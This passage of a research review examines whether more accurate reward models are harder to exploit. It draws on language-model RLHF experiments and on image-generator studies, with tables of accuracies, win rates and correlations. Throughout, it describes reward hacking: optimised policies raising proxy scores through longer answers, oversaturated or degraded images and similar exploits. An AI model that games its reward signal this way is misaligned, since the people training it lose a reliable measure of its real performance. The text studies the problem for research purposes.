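| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect but squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During roughly the first pass through the prompts, training on one of the trained reward models even worked better than training directly on ArmoRM, the gold judge. More accurate reward models held up better over longer training, while the gold reward under the trained models levelled off sooner and could decline. Accurate reward models also needed less KL divergence to reach a given gold reward.

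After half a pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs. But these figures cover only six reward models, including the artificial one. Among the five ordinary models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs correlate at 0.999, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. In three variants with a smaller policy, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold reward was only between 0.26 and 0.41. Its correlation with the gain in proxy reward was at least 0.66 throughout. Reward variance therefore predicts how fast a policy raises its proxy reward better than it predicts how much the policy improves.

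A further experiment used four public reward models and six starting policies. The best reward model depended on the policy, as the theory predicts. The results are also relevant to hacking because they include both proxy and gold rewards. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, a reward model called RM-Gemma-2B ranked 64.3% of the policy's outputs correctly. The proxy reward rose by 0.583 but the gold reward by only 0.094, or 16% as much. With GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which ranked 73.5% correctly, the gold reward rose by 58% as much as the proxy reward.

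RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate reward model on all six policies' outputs. For every policy, it also produced the largest rise in proxy reward, and the smallest share of that rise carried over to the gold reward. Reruns of three of the policies with GRPO gave the same result. This supports the view that less accurate reward models are more hackable, although RM-Gemma-2B also had the highest reward variance, so its policies may simply have been optimized further. The result would have been hard to predict from accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers, where RM-Gemma-2B scored 80.0% and GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which had a much larger share of its proxy gain carry over, scored 80.2%.

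### When a wrong score helps

An inaccurate reward model can also help by giving too low a score to an output that would otherwise draw the policy away from the best answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, from the same research group, analyses this case. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 20%, and all other answers have a true reward of −1. The average true reward is then −0.62. Under the update rule from the earlier example, the mediocre answer's number grows by $0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284$, and the best answer's by only $0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016$.

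The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre answer even if the reward model is perfect. Once it gives that answer almost every time, reward variance is close to zero and learning stalls. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1 would lead the policy directly to the best one. The paper proves that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the initial policy gives the best answer rarely enough.

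Something similar happened when the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints in each answer. The model sometimes learned only the easier constraint when it got half credit for satisfying one, but it could learn both when it got credit only for satisfying both. This difference appeared when one constraint was much easier than the other at the start of training, but not when they were about equally easy.

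Random errors don't seem to help in this way. Two studies added noise to rewards that came from checking answers automatically. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that corrupting up to 30% of the rewards usually left results close to those with clean rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20–30% noise. The studies disagree about how much harm noise does, but neither result shows a benefit.

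### Later evidence on the paradox

Chen and colleagues said that their finding needed testing with larger policies and other reward models. Some later results suggest the opposite. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a policy won 74.3% of its comparisons when its reward model was trained on clean labels, and 48.7% when 30% of the labels were flipped at random. The gold score fell late in training under the noisy reward model but not under the clean one, so here the worse reward model led to overoptimisation.

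*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, whose RewardBench scores rose with size from 92.0% to 95.2%. The largest trained the best policy on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, when the scoring corrected for style. The policy trained with the smallest tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest. This fits the view that accuracy protects against hacking, though the larger models might have been harder to exploit for reasons other than their accuracy. The researchers also caution that the reward model with the highest RewardBench score doesn't always train the best policy, and Malik and colleagues consider benchmark accuracy necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

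Reward models with similar accuracy can also produce policies of very different quality. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy against two reward models with similar benchmark scores. The proxy reward rose in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

The closest thing to a replication is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies language models that act as judges. It trained policies against successive versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge and found that the most accurate version does not necessarily train the best policy. A separate experiment compared a judge trained for the task with an off-the-shelf one, rating their policies by Elo scores based on wins and losses decided by a gold judge. When both judges reasoned before answering, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the off-the-shelf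 judge's policy stood at 542. A better judge can therefore produce a much higher peak and still leave a worse policy if training continues too long. When the judges answered without reasoning first, the trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout.

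## Image generators: are weak reward models exploited first?

Most of the evidence so far comes from language models. For image generators, Ba and colleagues state that reward models with lower preference accuracy are easier to exploit, and they designed a training method around this claim. Their results give it some support, but several of their published numbers are evidence against it.

### The hypothesis

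They reason that a picture looks good because of many things at once, so an inaccurate reward model, which often disagrees with people, must base part of its score on a simpler surface feature that good pictures happen to share. A generator can exaggerate that feature. A reward model that agrees with people across many prompts should have fewer such features to exploit.

Ba and colleagues sorted four reward models by their accuracy on pairs from Pick-a-Pic and from Pick-High, a dataset of their own.

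| Reward model | What it scores | Accuracy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | How well the image matches the prompt | 60.30% | Weak |
| HPS (the HPSv2 of earlier sections) | Human preference | 72.88% | Weak |
| ICT | How fully the image contains what the prompt describes | 87.58% | Strong |
| HP | How appealing the image is, without seeing the prompt | 88.47% | Strong |

ICT stands for "image-contained-text" and HP for "high-preference". Both models and Pick-High come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

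The 2026 paper also defines a hacked image. For each prompt, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of images that people would find acceptable, $R^k$ the score from the $k$-th reward model, and $Q$ the quality that people perceive. An image $x$ is hacked if, for at least one $k$,

$$R^k(x) > \max_{x' \in \mathcal{F}} R^k(x') \quad \text{and} \quad Q(x) < \min_{x' \in \mathcal{F}} Q(x')$$

A hacked image scores higher than every acceptable image on some reward model but looks worse than all of them. This definition is strict, so an over-saturated picture that people still find acceptable doesn't count, however much its colours raised its score.

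The definition doesn't involve accuracy, and the theory assumes the claim about weak reward models. The formal argument is about a different cause of hacking. Earlier methods minimise a loss of the form $C - \sum_k w_k R^k(x)$, with the same constant $C$ for all prompts, although the best score an acceptable picture can reach varies from prompt to prompt. Ba and colleagues argue that this single target pushes the scores for some prompts past that limit. But the constant can't be the cause, because it drops out of the gradient, so changing it wouldn't affect training. The scores pass the limit because the loss keeps falling as long as they rise.

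### The joint training run

Ba and colleagues propose a method that trains the generator toward scores it can reach. Before training, the generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, makes 50 images for each prompt, and all four reward models score them. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward model and higher on at least one. The scores of the images that no other image dominates form the prompt's *Pareto frontier*. During training, the method pairs the generator's new images with points on the frontier so that the total distance between their scores is as small as possible, a calculation known as optimal transport. It then adjusts the generator to reduce that distance.

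Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks the results. It receives an image from the original generator and four examples of broken images, one for each reward model, each with a description of its fault. If it detects even a slight breakdown, it removes the reward model whose typical fault matches and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. In a separate test on 200 images, its verdicts agreed with those of human experts 90.5% of the time.

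In the run Ba and colleagues describe, training began with four reward models (HPS, CLIP, ICT and HP). At step 200, GPT-4o detected over-saturated colours, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes and attributed them to HPS, so training returned to step 100 and continued without it. No problems appeared from step 300 to step 500. At step 600, GPT-4o detected pixelated textures and lost detail and attributed them to CLIP, so training returned to step 500 and continued with only ICT and HP. It stayed stable up to step 800, when a second phase began in which the targets come from the current generator's best images.

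Both weak reward models failed and both strong ones survived, as the hypothesis predicts. Ba and colleagues write that their experiments confirm it.

### Evidence in its favour

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, supports dropping HPS and CLIP. It measures what Ba and colleagues call the joint domination rate, the share of images that beat the original generator's image on all the reward models at once. This rate was 7.35% when training used only the precomputed frontiers and kept all four reward models throughout. Adding the GPT-4o inspections doubled it to 14.89%. However, the inspections also restore earlier checkpoints, and no run tested having GPT-4o remove the strong models instead.

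Human judgments give more direct support. Ten annotators compared images from the full method and its rivals, using prompts from DiffusionDB. They preferred the full method to the original generator in 76.34% of comparisons, to a generator trained only on HPS in 74.19%, and to one trained only on HP in 61.29%. By this measure, training on HPS alone barely improved the generator, while training on HP alone improved it much more. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that people would prefer the HP-trained generator to the HPS-trained one about 64% of the time.

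The 13-point gap between the HP and HPS results may be less certain than it looks. Ba and colleagues mention 300 prompts, but all seven win rates they report are multiples of 1/93 (61.29% is 57/93, for example), which suggests about 93 comparisons for each rival. With that many comparisons, the gap's margin of error would also be about 13 points. The human study also didn't cover generators trained only on CLIP or only on ICT.

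The most extreme example comes from the 2025 paper, in which researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on several reward models, one at a time, for 3,000 steps. They tested the results with GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. After training on CLIP, the generator's score fell from 0.69 to 0.13, even though CLIP is meant to measure how well an image matches its prompt. When asked for a single object, the generator got it right 38% of the time, down from 99% before training.

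But ImageReward is a counterexample in the same experiment. Its accuracy on the same test was 63.81%, only three and a half points above CLIP's, yet the generator trained on it scored 0.70 on GenEval. The generator trained on HPS scored 0.69, and the one trained on PickScore, the most accurate of the older reward models at 79.04%, scored 0.66. Apart from CLIP, the more accurate of these older models led to slightly worse results. The ImageReward generator may have scored well because it learned slowly, since Ba and colleagues saw almost no difference between its images before and after training. GenEval also measures only whether the image fits the prompt. The 2025 results don't include the collapsed generator's CLIP score, so we can't tell whether the optimiser exploited CLIP or training became unstable.

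### The order of failure

In the joint run, CLIP lasted three times as long as HPS, even though HPS is more than 12 points more accurate. If lower accuracy meant earlier failure, CLIP would have failed first.

HPS may have failed first because training optimised it hardest. Ba and colleagues also trained generators on a plain weighted sum of the four scores. With equal weights, the HPS score rose for 83% of images, while the other three rose for between 47% and 52%. Even when ICT and HP had four times the weight of HPS and CLIP, HPS rose for 80%. HPS was evidently much easier to raise than the others. If that is why it failed first, the joint run is weak evidence about which reward model would fail first under equal pressure.

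It is also unclear whether HPS caused the hacking. Ba and colleagues report the average scores of 50 images for one prompt at several points in training, and say human experts saw hacking caused by HPS from step 200 on.

| Training step | CLIP | HPS | ICT | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2879 | 0.2556 | 0.7835 | 0.7792 |
| 200 | 0.2673 | 0.2528 | 0.8329 | 0.7796 |
| 300 | 0.2200 | 0.2448 | 0.8729 | 0.7802 |
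| 400 | 0.1917 | 0.2296 | 0.8580 | 0.7799 |
| 500 | 0.1592 | 0.2238 | 0.8658 | 0.7804 |

An exploited reward model should give rising scores to worsening images. The HPS score fell at every step and the CLIP score fell by 45%, while the ICT and HP scores rose. HP's score rose by only 0.0012, but that is about one standard deviation of its scores. If the experts were right that the images were getting worse, ICT and HP, the strong reward models, gave higher scores to worse images.

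Ba and colleagues conclude instead from these figures that simple statistics can't identify the reward model responsible, so they use GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's diagnosis is based on how the images look. Its instructions associate HPS with over-saturation, distorted sharpness and stripes, and HP with edge artefacts and over-saturated colour transitions. Over-saturation appears in both descriptions, so it is weak evidence that HPS in particular is responsible. One prompt is enough to cast doubt on the diagnosis, but not to settle the matter.

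A run that trained on CLIP alone raises a similar problem for ICT. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and the ICT score by 6.2%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. So the score from ICT, a strong reward model, rose along with CLIP's, while the score from a weak one fell.

The strong reward models can also fail. Ba and colleagues collected examples of broken images for all four. ICT causes the mildest damage, with overly smooth transitions and a lack of depth. Each reward model produces much the same faults under different training methods, which suggests that the faults come from the reward models rather than from a particular training run. The hypothesis can therefore only be about how soon or how badly a reward model fails.

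### Training on one reward model at a time

Ba and colleagues trained four generators, each on a single reward model, so it is clear which reward model caused the damage in each case. They compared each generator's images with the original generator's on a standard set of prompts. Besides the joint domination rate, they report a joint collapse rate, the share of images that do worse than the original on all four reward models. The table also gives the share of images whose score rose on the reward model used in training, followed by the average share for the other three, which we calculated from the published win rates.

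| Trained on | Accuracy | Own score rose | Other three rose (average) | Joint domination | Joint collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.30% | 52.6% | 47.6% | 8.09% | 9.07% |
| HPS | 72.88% | 88.3% | 43.0% | 8.03% | 3.06% |
| ICT | 87.58% | 57.0% | 44.2% | 7.66% | 10.17% |
| HP | 88.47% | 90.3% | 51.3% | 13.73% | 4.11% |

The collapse rates don't follow accuracy. ICT, a strong model, has the highest rate, and HPS, a weak one, has the lowest. After training on ICT, more images scored worse on all four reward models than scored better on all four.

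However, the collapse rate is a poor measure of hacking. Hacking raises an image's score on the reward model used in training, but an image counts as collapsed only if that score also fell. A generator that hacked its reward model on every image would therefore have a collapse rate of zero. The HPS and HP runs have low rates partly because training raised this score for about nine images in ten, so at most about one in ten could count as collapsed.

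Some collapses also happen by chance. If the original generator drew two images for the same prompt and the four scores were independent, the second image would do worse on all four one time in 16, or 6.25%. The scores tend to agree somewhat, so the chance rate is probably higher. Rates of 9% or 10% may therefore reflect little more than random variation between images.

The scores of the other three reward models are more informative, provided we compare runs that raised the score they were trained on about equally often. HPS and HP form one such pair. The other three scores fell more often than they rose after training on HPS, but not after training on HP, which supports the hypothesis and agrees with the human judges. This comparison is imperfect because ICT, one of the three models scoring the HP run, learned from the same data as HP. In the other pair, CLIP and ICT, training on the less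 accurate model did slightly less damage to the other scores.

Ba and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each of these runs, so their results don't show what happened later in training. This is probably why the CLIP-trained generator looks almost unchanged here, although it collapsed completely in the 2025 paper. Their training curves show that the share of images that improved on both ICT and HP fell rapidly in the single-reward runs, which they interpret as hacking.

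### Where the accuracies come from

Which reward models count as "strong" or "weak" depends on the test set, and Pick-High is an unusual one. The 2025 researchers took 360,000 short prompts from Pick-a-Pic, had a small language model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet add detail and style to them, and generated one new image from each refined prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They grouped each new image with two Pick-a-Pic images for the same original prompt, one of which a person had already preferred to the other. They assumed that the new image in each triplet was the best, followed by the image the person chose and then the rejected one.

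People chose only the order of the last two images in each triplet. The researchers filtered out prompts that didn't preserve the original idea, and experts who checked a sample of 1,000 items found that 95% of the images met the requirements. This doesn't show that those images would win a comparison, but the assumed order is plausible for most triplets because a newer generator with a more detailed prompt usually makes a more attractive picture.

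The published accuracy averages three kinds of pair, and the 2025 paper also gives the results for each kind.

| Reward model | Human-labelled pairs | New image vs chosen | New image vs rejected | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.29% | 52.80% | 63.79% | 60.30% |
| ImageReward | 64.58% | 58.02% | 68.84% | 63.81% |
| ICT | 64.65% | 100% | 100% | 87.58% |
| HP | 64.97% | 100% | 100% | 88.47% |
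| HPS | 66.98% | 71.63% | 80.04% | 72.88% |
| PickScore | 74.80% | 75.37% | 86.94% | 79.04% |

On pairs labelled by people, ICT and HP trail HPS and barely beat CLIP. Their whole lead comes from pairs in which the researchers assumed that the new image was better, and both models were trained on triplets of the same kind. ICT was trained to give every new image a score of 1 and the other images usually less. HP was trained to score the new image above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. Their 100% accuracy on pairs with a new image shows that they can recognise images made in this way. People disagree about pictures too often for any model to reach 100% on real human choices.

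If we rank the four models by human-labelled pairs alone, HPS becomes the strongest, and it was the first to fail in the joint run. But the four scores are within 2.7 points of each other, and the margin of error would be about 4 points with 500 test pairs, the size of the original Pick-a-Pic test set. We can hardly call any of the models strong or weak based on these results.

The assumed pairs may still measure something useful. Older reward models derived from CLIP tend to give lower scores to images with more detail than the prompt asks for, which the 2025 researchers aimed to correct. A reward model that favours detailed images could guide a modern generator better, even if it is no better at predicting old human choices.

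PickScore has the highest accuracy on human-labelled pairs by almost eight points, helped by having been trained on Pick-a-Pic. Yet the researchers report that training the generator with PickScore distorted style and colour. The generator's GenEval score for colours fell from 0.80 to 0.74, and its score for giving each object the right colour fell from 0.55 to 0.48. In a comparison on 300 prompts, annotators preferred the HP-trained generator to the PickScore-trained one 61.7% of the time. This result agrees with the published averages, on which HP beats PickScore, but not with the accuracies on human-labelled pairs.

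The ICT and HP scores did not reflect the colour problem. After training on PickScore, the average ICT score rose from 0.910 to 0.929 and the average HP score from 0.777 to 0.779. ICT was also a less effective reward than its accuracy suggests. Annotators preferred the ICT-trained generator to the original in only 56.2% of comparisons and the HP-trained generator in 70.9%, although the two reward models' published accuracies differ by less than a percentage point.

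### What four reward models can show

If accuracy had nothing to do with hacking and the joint run removed two of the four reward models at random, it would still remove the two least accurate ones one time in six. This is also a single run, and each removal changed the conditions for the models that remained.

The four models differ in much more than accuracy. ICT and HP were trained on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a close relative of the generator that Ba and colleagues optimised, and the training prompts also came from Pick-High. ICT and HP may have held up better because they had been trained on similar images. That would fit Wolf and colleagues' finding that retraining a reward model on the policy's current outputs reduces overoptimisation. If so, the source of the training data would matter more than accuracy on a general test set.

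Joint training also makes each reward model harder to exploit than it would be alone, because the others penalise some of the damage. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that combining rewards delays hacking and makes it milder but doesn't remove it, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* also found only a partial benefit. A reward model that isn't exploited in joint training might still be exploited when used alone, as the broken images from ICT and HP suggest.

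The results from these four models show that high accuracy on Pick-High doesn't prevent breakdown and that accuracy didn't determine the order of failure in this run, but four models are too few to establish a general trend in either direction. A better test would use several versions of one reward model that differ only in accuracy, train a generator on each until all had moved equally far from the starting point, and have people judge the images throughout.

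### Newer reward models

HPSv3, the most accurate of the five image scorers compared earlier, can also be exploited. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version of GRPO, using HPSv3 as the reward model. One prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. Kao and colleagues think reward models of this kind overvalue people, bright light, high contrast and sharp detail.

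HPSv3 is more accurate than PickScore on all five test sets compared earlier, but training on HPSv3 produced lower benchmark scores in three of four comparisons. On UniGenBench++, a close relative of UniGenBench, training on HPSv3 lowered the overall score from 61.0 to 58.8 for short prompts and from 64.0 to 62.6 for long ones, while training on PickScore left the scores almost unchanged, at 61.0 and 64.4. On TIIF, which tests how well generators follow instructions, HPSv3 raised the score from 65.3 to 68.8 for short prompts and from 62.7 to 64.3 for long ones, with much of the gain coming from better rendering of text. PickScore raised the scores to 68.3 and 66.1.

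The drop of about two points on short prompts is also close to the drop Wang and colleagues found on UniGenBench after training on HPSv2. The two experiments used different generators, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but it is not evidence that HPSv3's higher accuracy protected better against reward hacking.

A far larger dataset didn't prevent exploitation either. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with 27 billion parameters on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of AI models. They then optimised FLUX.2-dev, a recent image generator, against either this reward model or PickScore. In both cases the reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined. The images increasingly left out things described in the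 prompt.

The larger reward model had no consistent advantage. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the trained generator's images to the original's, at the best of five checkpoints. The Ideogram 4 runs also included a reward for rendering text correctly.

| Generator | Judge | Trained on the Arena model | Trained on PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.7% | 46.1% |
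| FLUX.2-dev | GPT-5.4 | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.6% | 33.4% |
| Ideogram 4 | GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 40.3% |

PickScore did better in three of the four rows. A result below 50% means that training made the generator worse, so both reward models seriously damaged Ideogram 4, the stronger generator before training.

The evidence fits the hypothesis better when the reward models are closely related. *HPSv3++* (2026) presents a successor to HPSv3 that raises accuracy on the HPDv3 test set from 76.9% to 86.7%. Its developers trained the generator Qwen-Image on each reward model with the same settings, and 12 annotators compared the results on 100 prompts. The annotators preferred the generator trained on the new model 77.5% of the time. But the new model also learned from unlabelled images that generators had produced at various stages of reinforcement learning, and it takes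 the training stage into account when scoring an image. Either change could make it harder to exploit, regardless of its accuracy on HPDv3. On the older ImageRewardDB and Pick-a-Pic tests, it is slightly less accurate than HPSv3.

Ban and colleagues came closer to varying one thing at a time. They saved their reward model at several points during its single pass through the votes and trained FLUX.2-dev on each version. These runs also rewarded images for including what the prompt asked for and, on strict prompts, for leaving out anything else. The trained generator beat the original in 53.7% of comparisons when the reward model had trained on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% at 100,000, 61.1% at 500,000 and 64.2% at the full 5.6 million. The number of votes only approximates accuracy, each result comes from one run, and the figures again describe the best checkpoint. The results show that a better-trained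 reward model can improve the generator more when other rewards cover some of what it misses. They don't show whether it would take longer to exploit if used alone.

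## How well benchmark accuracy predicts the result of optimisation

Each experiment on image generators compares only a few reward models, and these usually differ in more than accuracy. Language-model researchers have run larger comparisons, with as many as 113 reward models. They score each reward model on a benchmark, optimise a policy against that model, and check whether more accurate models gave better policies. Accuracy predicts the result fairly well for best-of-n sampling but less well for reinforcement learning. In one set of reinforcement learning runs, more accurate reward models tended to give worse policies once the three worst reward models were left out.

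### Ten reward models that take turns as the judge

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same roughly 105,000 preference pairs, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the true reward with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They optimised a Llama 3 policy with 8 billion parameters using best-of-n with 1,280 samples per prompt and, separately, PPO without a KL penalty.

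For each combination they compared two policies, one optimised against the proxy and one optimised in the same way against the true reward itself:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}$$

The normalised drop ratio (NDR) is the share of the attainable gain that the policy keeps, so despite its name, higher is better. An NDR of 1 means that optimising the proxy worked as well as optimising the true reward, 0.5 means that half of the gain was lost, and a negative value means that the policy ended up worse than it started. For best-of-n, the normal-noise model predicts an NDR of $\sqrt{d}$.

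The Spearman correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the gain kept was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. This measure compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Wen and colleagues also checked where the most accurate proxy's policy ranked among the nine, and averaged one divided by that rank. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with about 0.31 for picking a proxy at random. So choosing by accuracy helped, but it often missed the best policy.

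The setting also favoured accuracy as a predictor. Randomly flipped labels resemble independent noise, and all ten reward models shared an architecture and training prompts. Real reward models have systematic errors that differ between developers.

Even so, proxies with similar accuracy could behave very differently. As best-of-n drew more samples, the true reward hardly fell when the judge was the reward model trained on clean labels, but it declined noticeably under nearly every proxy when the judge was one trained with 15% of its labels flipped. The share of gain kept can't distinguish these cases by itself, because a value of 0.6 could come from a policy that is still improving slowly or from one that reached 0.9 and then got worse.

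### Good at choosing, bad at training

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on a far more varied group of 113 reward models. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, including mathematics, programming and factual recall, and each reward model picked one answer per question. The average score of the picked answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's score on RewardBench 2. The researchers chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many answers right that it mattered little which one a reward model picked.

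They then used PPO to train the same policy against 17 reward models and measured the results on nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before training. The table shows six of the runs. The best-of-16 and PPO columns come from different sets of tests, so their scores can't be compared.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
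| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine of the 17 reward models were built from Tulu models, were trained on data that included the Tulu preference set, and had decent benchmark scores, from 49.8 to 68.5. Their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and higher benchmark scores in this group did not lead to better policies. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, or trained only on the Skywork data, had some of the highest benchmark scores but produced worse policies. The reward model with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

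The overall correlation therefore depends on which reward models we include. The published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between RewardBench 2 and the PPO result across all 17 models, but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones, one of which scored just 6.1. For best-of-16, leaving them out only lowers the correlation from 0.91 to 0.65. Benchmark scores can easily distinguish a broken reward model from a working one, but developers usually have to choose between working ones.

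The Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among answers written by the policy that PPO then trained, so poor judgement of the starting policy's outputs is unlikely to explain their results. The preference data can't be the whole explanation either. One Llama-based model was trained on the same Tulu data as several Tulu-based models, yet its policy scored at least three points lower than theirs. The two families are also closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both derived from the same pretrained model.

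Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share its lineage with the policy. They repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and the gap remained, but they don't establish what caused it. The Llama-based reward models may have become less reliable as the policy changed, which would be a form of hacking, or their scores may have varied too little across the policy's outputs for it to learn quickly. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. We therefore know that no checkpoint from the worst of these runs was much better than the starting policy, but not whether the policy got worse or barely changed.

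### Comparisons from 2026

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* is the closest replication. It trained four small language models against 13 reward models chosen to span a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. The training method was RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that credits each output with its score minus the average score of the other outputs for the same prompt. Scores from another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward, and each result is the average of three runs.

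The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 for all four policies and negative in some settings. The same pattern appeared with other prompts, with a different judge, and when accuracy was measured on RewardBench 2 itself.

This relationship is weaker than the one Wen and colleagues found for PPO, but the two results may not conflict. With 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8. The 13 were also real reward models from different developers, so they probably differ in more ways than Wen and colleagues' ten copies, which were trained on labels with different amounts of noise.

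*R-Align* reports similarly low correlations for reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. Their accuracy on three benchmarks had correlations of 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 with the quality of the policies they trained. On the first benchmark, HelpSteer3, all the reward models had accuracies between 73% and 76%, so accuracy could not be expected to predict much. A stricter score, which also checks whether the reward model's reasons are sound, had a correlation of 0.95 on the same benchmark, which suggests that it picks up something accuracy misses. A reward model that picks the right answer for a bad reason is counted as accurate on that pair, but the same reason may lead it to pick the wrong answer on the next.

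Other recent figures are too imprecise to help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual's preferences, reports Spearman correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. It presents these as an improvement on two older benchmarks, whose correlations range from 0.03 to 0.14. After rounding, all of these values are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the rankings contained only six reward models. With six, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, ranks reward models by their best-of-16 picks across four policies. It grades the picks with BERTScore, an automatic measure that the paper acknowledges doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

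### Asking people about the trained policies

All of these studies used a test or another model to judge the policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PPE, used human votes instead. The researchers selected nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. For each reward model, the researchers then trained a copy of Llama with DPO on pairs of answers, with the top-ranked answer labelled as better and one from a randomly chosen lower rank labelled as worse. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes, including votes on some models without this training.

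The untrained policy got an Arena score of 1178. The best of the nine trained policies, trained with the reward model Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the untrained policy. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained policy, though within the margin of error. The policy trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine reward models, scored lowest.

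RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. Of the measures that Frick and colleagues computed from human votes, plain pairwise accuracy predicted the Arena scores best. They also used each reward model to rank 20 well-known language models and compared this ranking with the one from human votes. Agreement between the two rankings barely predicted how well the trained policies did. A reward model can rank 20 language models correctly on average while misjudging many individual answers, and DPO learns from those individual judgments.

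Accuracy predicted the result of optimisation even better when Frick and colleagues looked at a reward model's weaker categories instead of its average over categories such as mathematics, coding and hard prompts, with the correlation peaking at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any category in which its reward model is weak. This is plausible in general but fits their experiment poorly, because the policies did not search for high scores. Each reward model scored one fixed set of answers from the untrained policy, and training could only teach the policy to imitate the reward model's choices, including the bad ones.

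The reported correlation for the whole benchmark is 0.77. With nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried 12 measures in 12 domains, and with so many combinations, some would fit well by chance.

The votes that measured accuracy and the votes that judged the policies came from the same website, so the voters probably had similar biases, which may also have inflated the correlations. If voters favoured long or heavily formatted answers, a reward model that scored such answers highly would look accurate and would also train a popular policy. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while those with accuracy on checkable answers didn't change. Style therefore seems to explain only a little of the result.

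### Measuring the gap between proxy and true reward

A correlation with the quality of the final policy doesn't show how much the policy exploited its reward model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to measure that directly. They used 14 public reward models and two policies on 500 school mathematics problems, where the true reward is simply whether the answer is correct. For each reward model they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples and fitted the best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues to the true reward, $f$, and to the proxy reward, $g$. Their "degree of overoptimisation" is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one:

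$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(s) - g(s)|\, ds}{\int_0^k f(s)\, ds}$$

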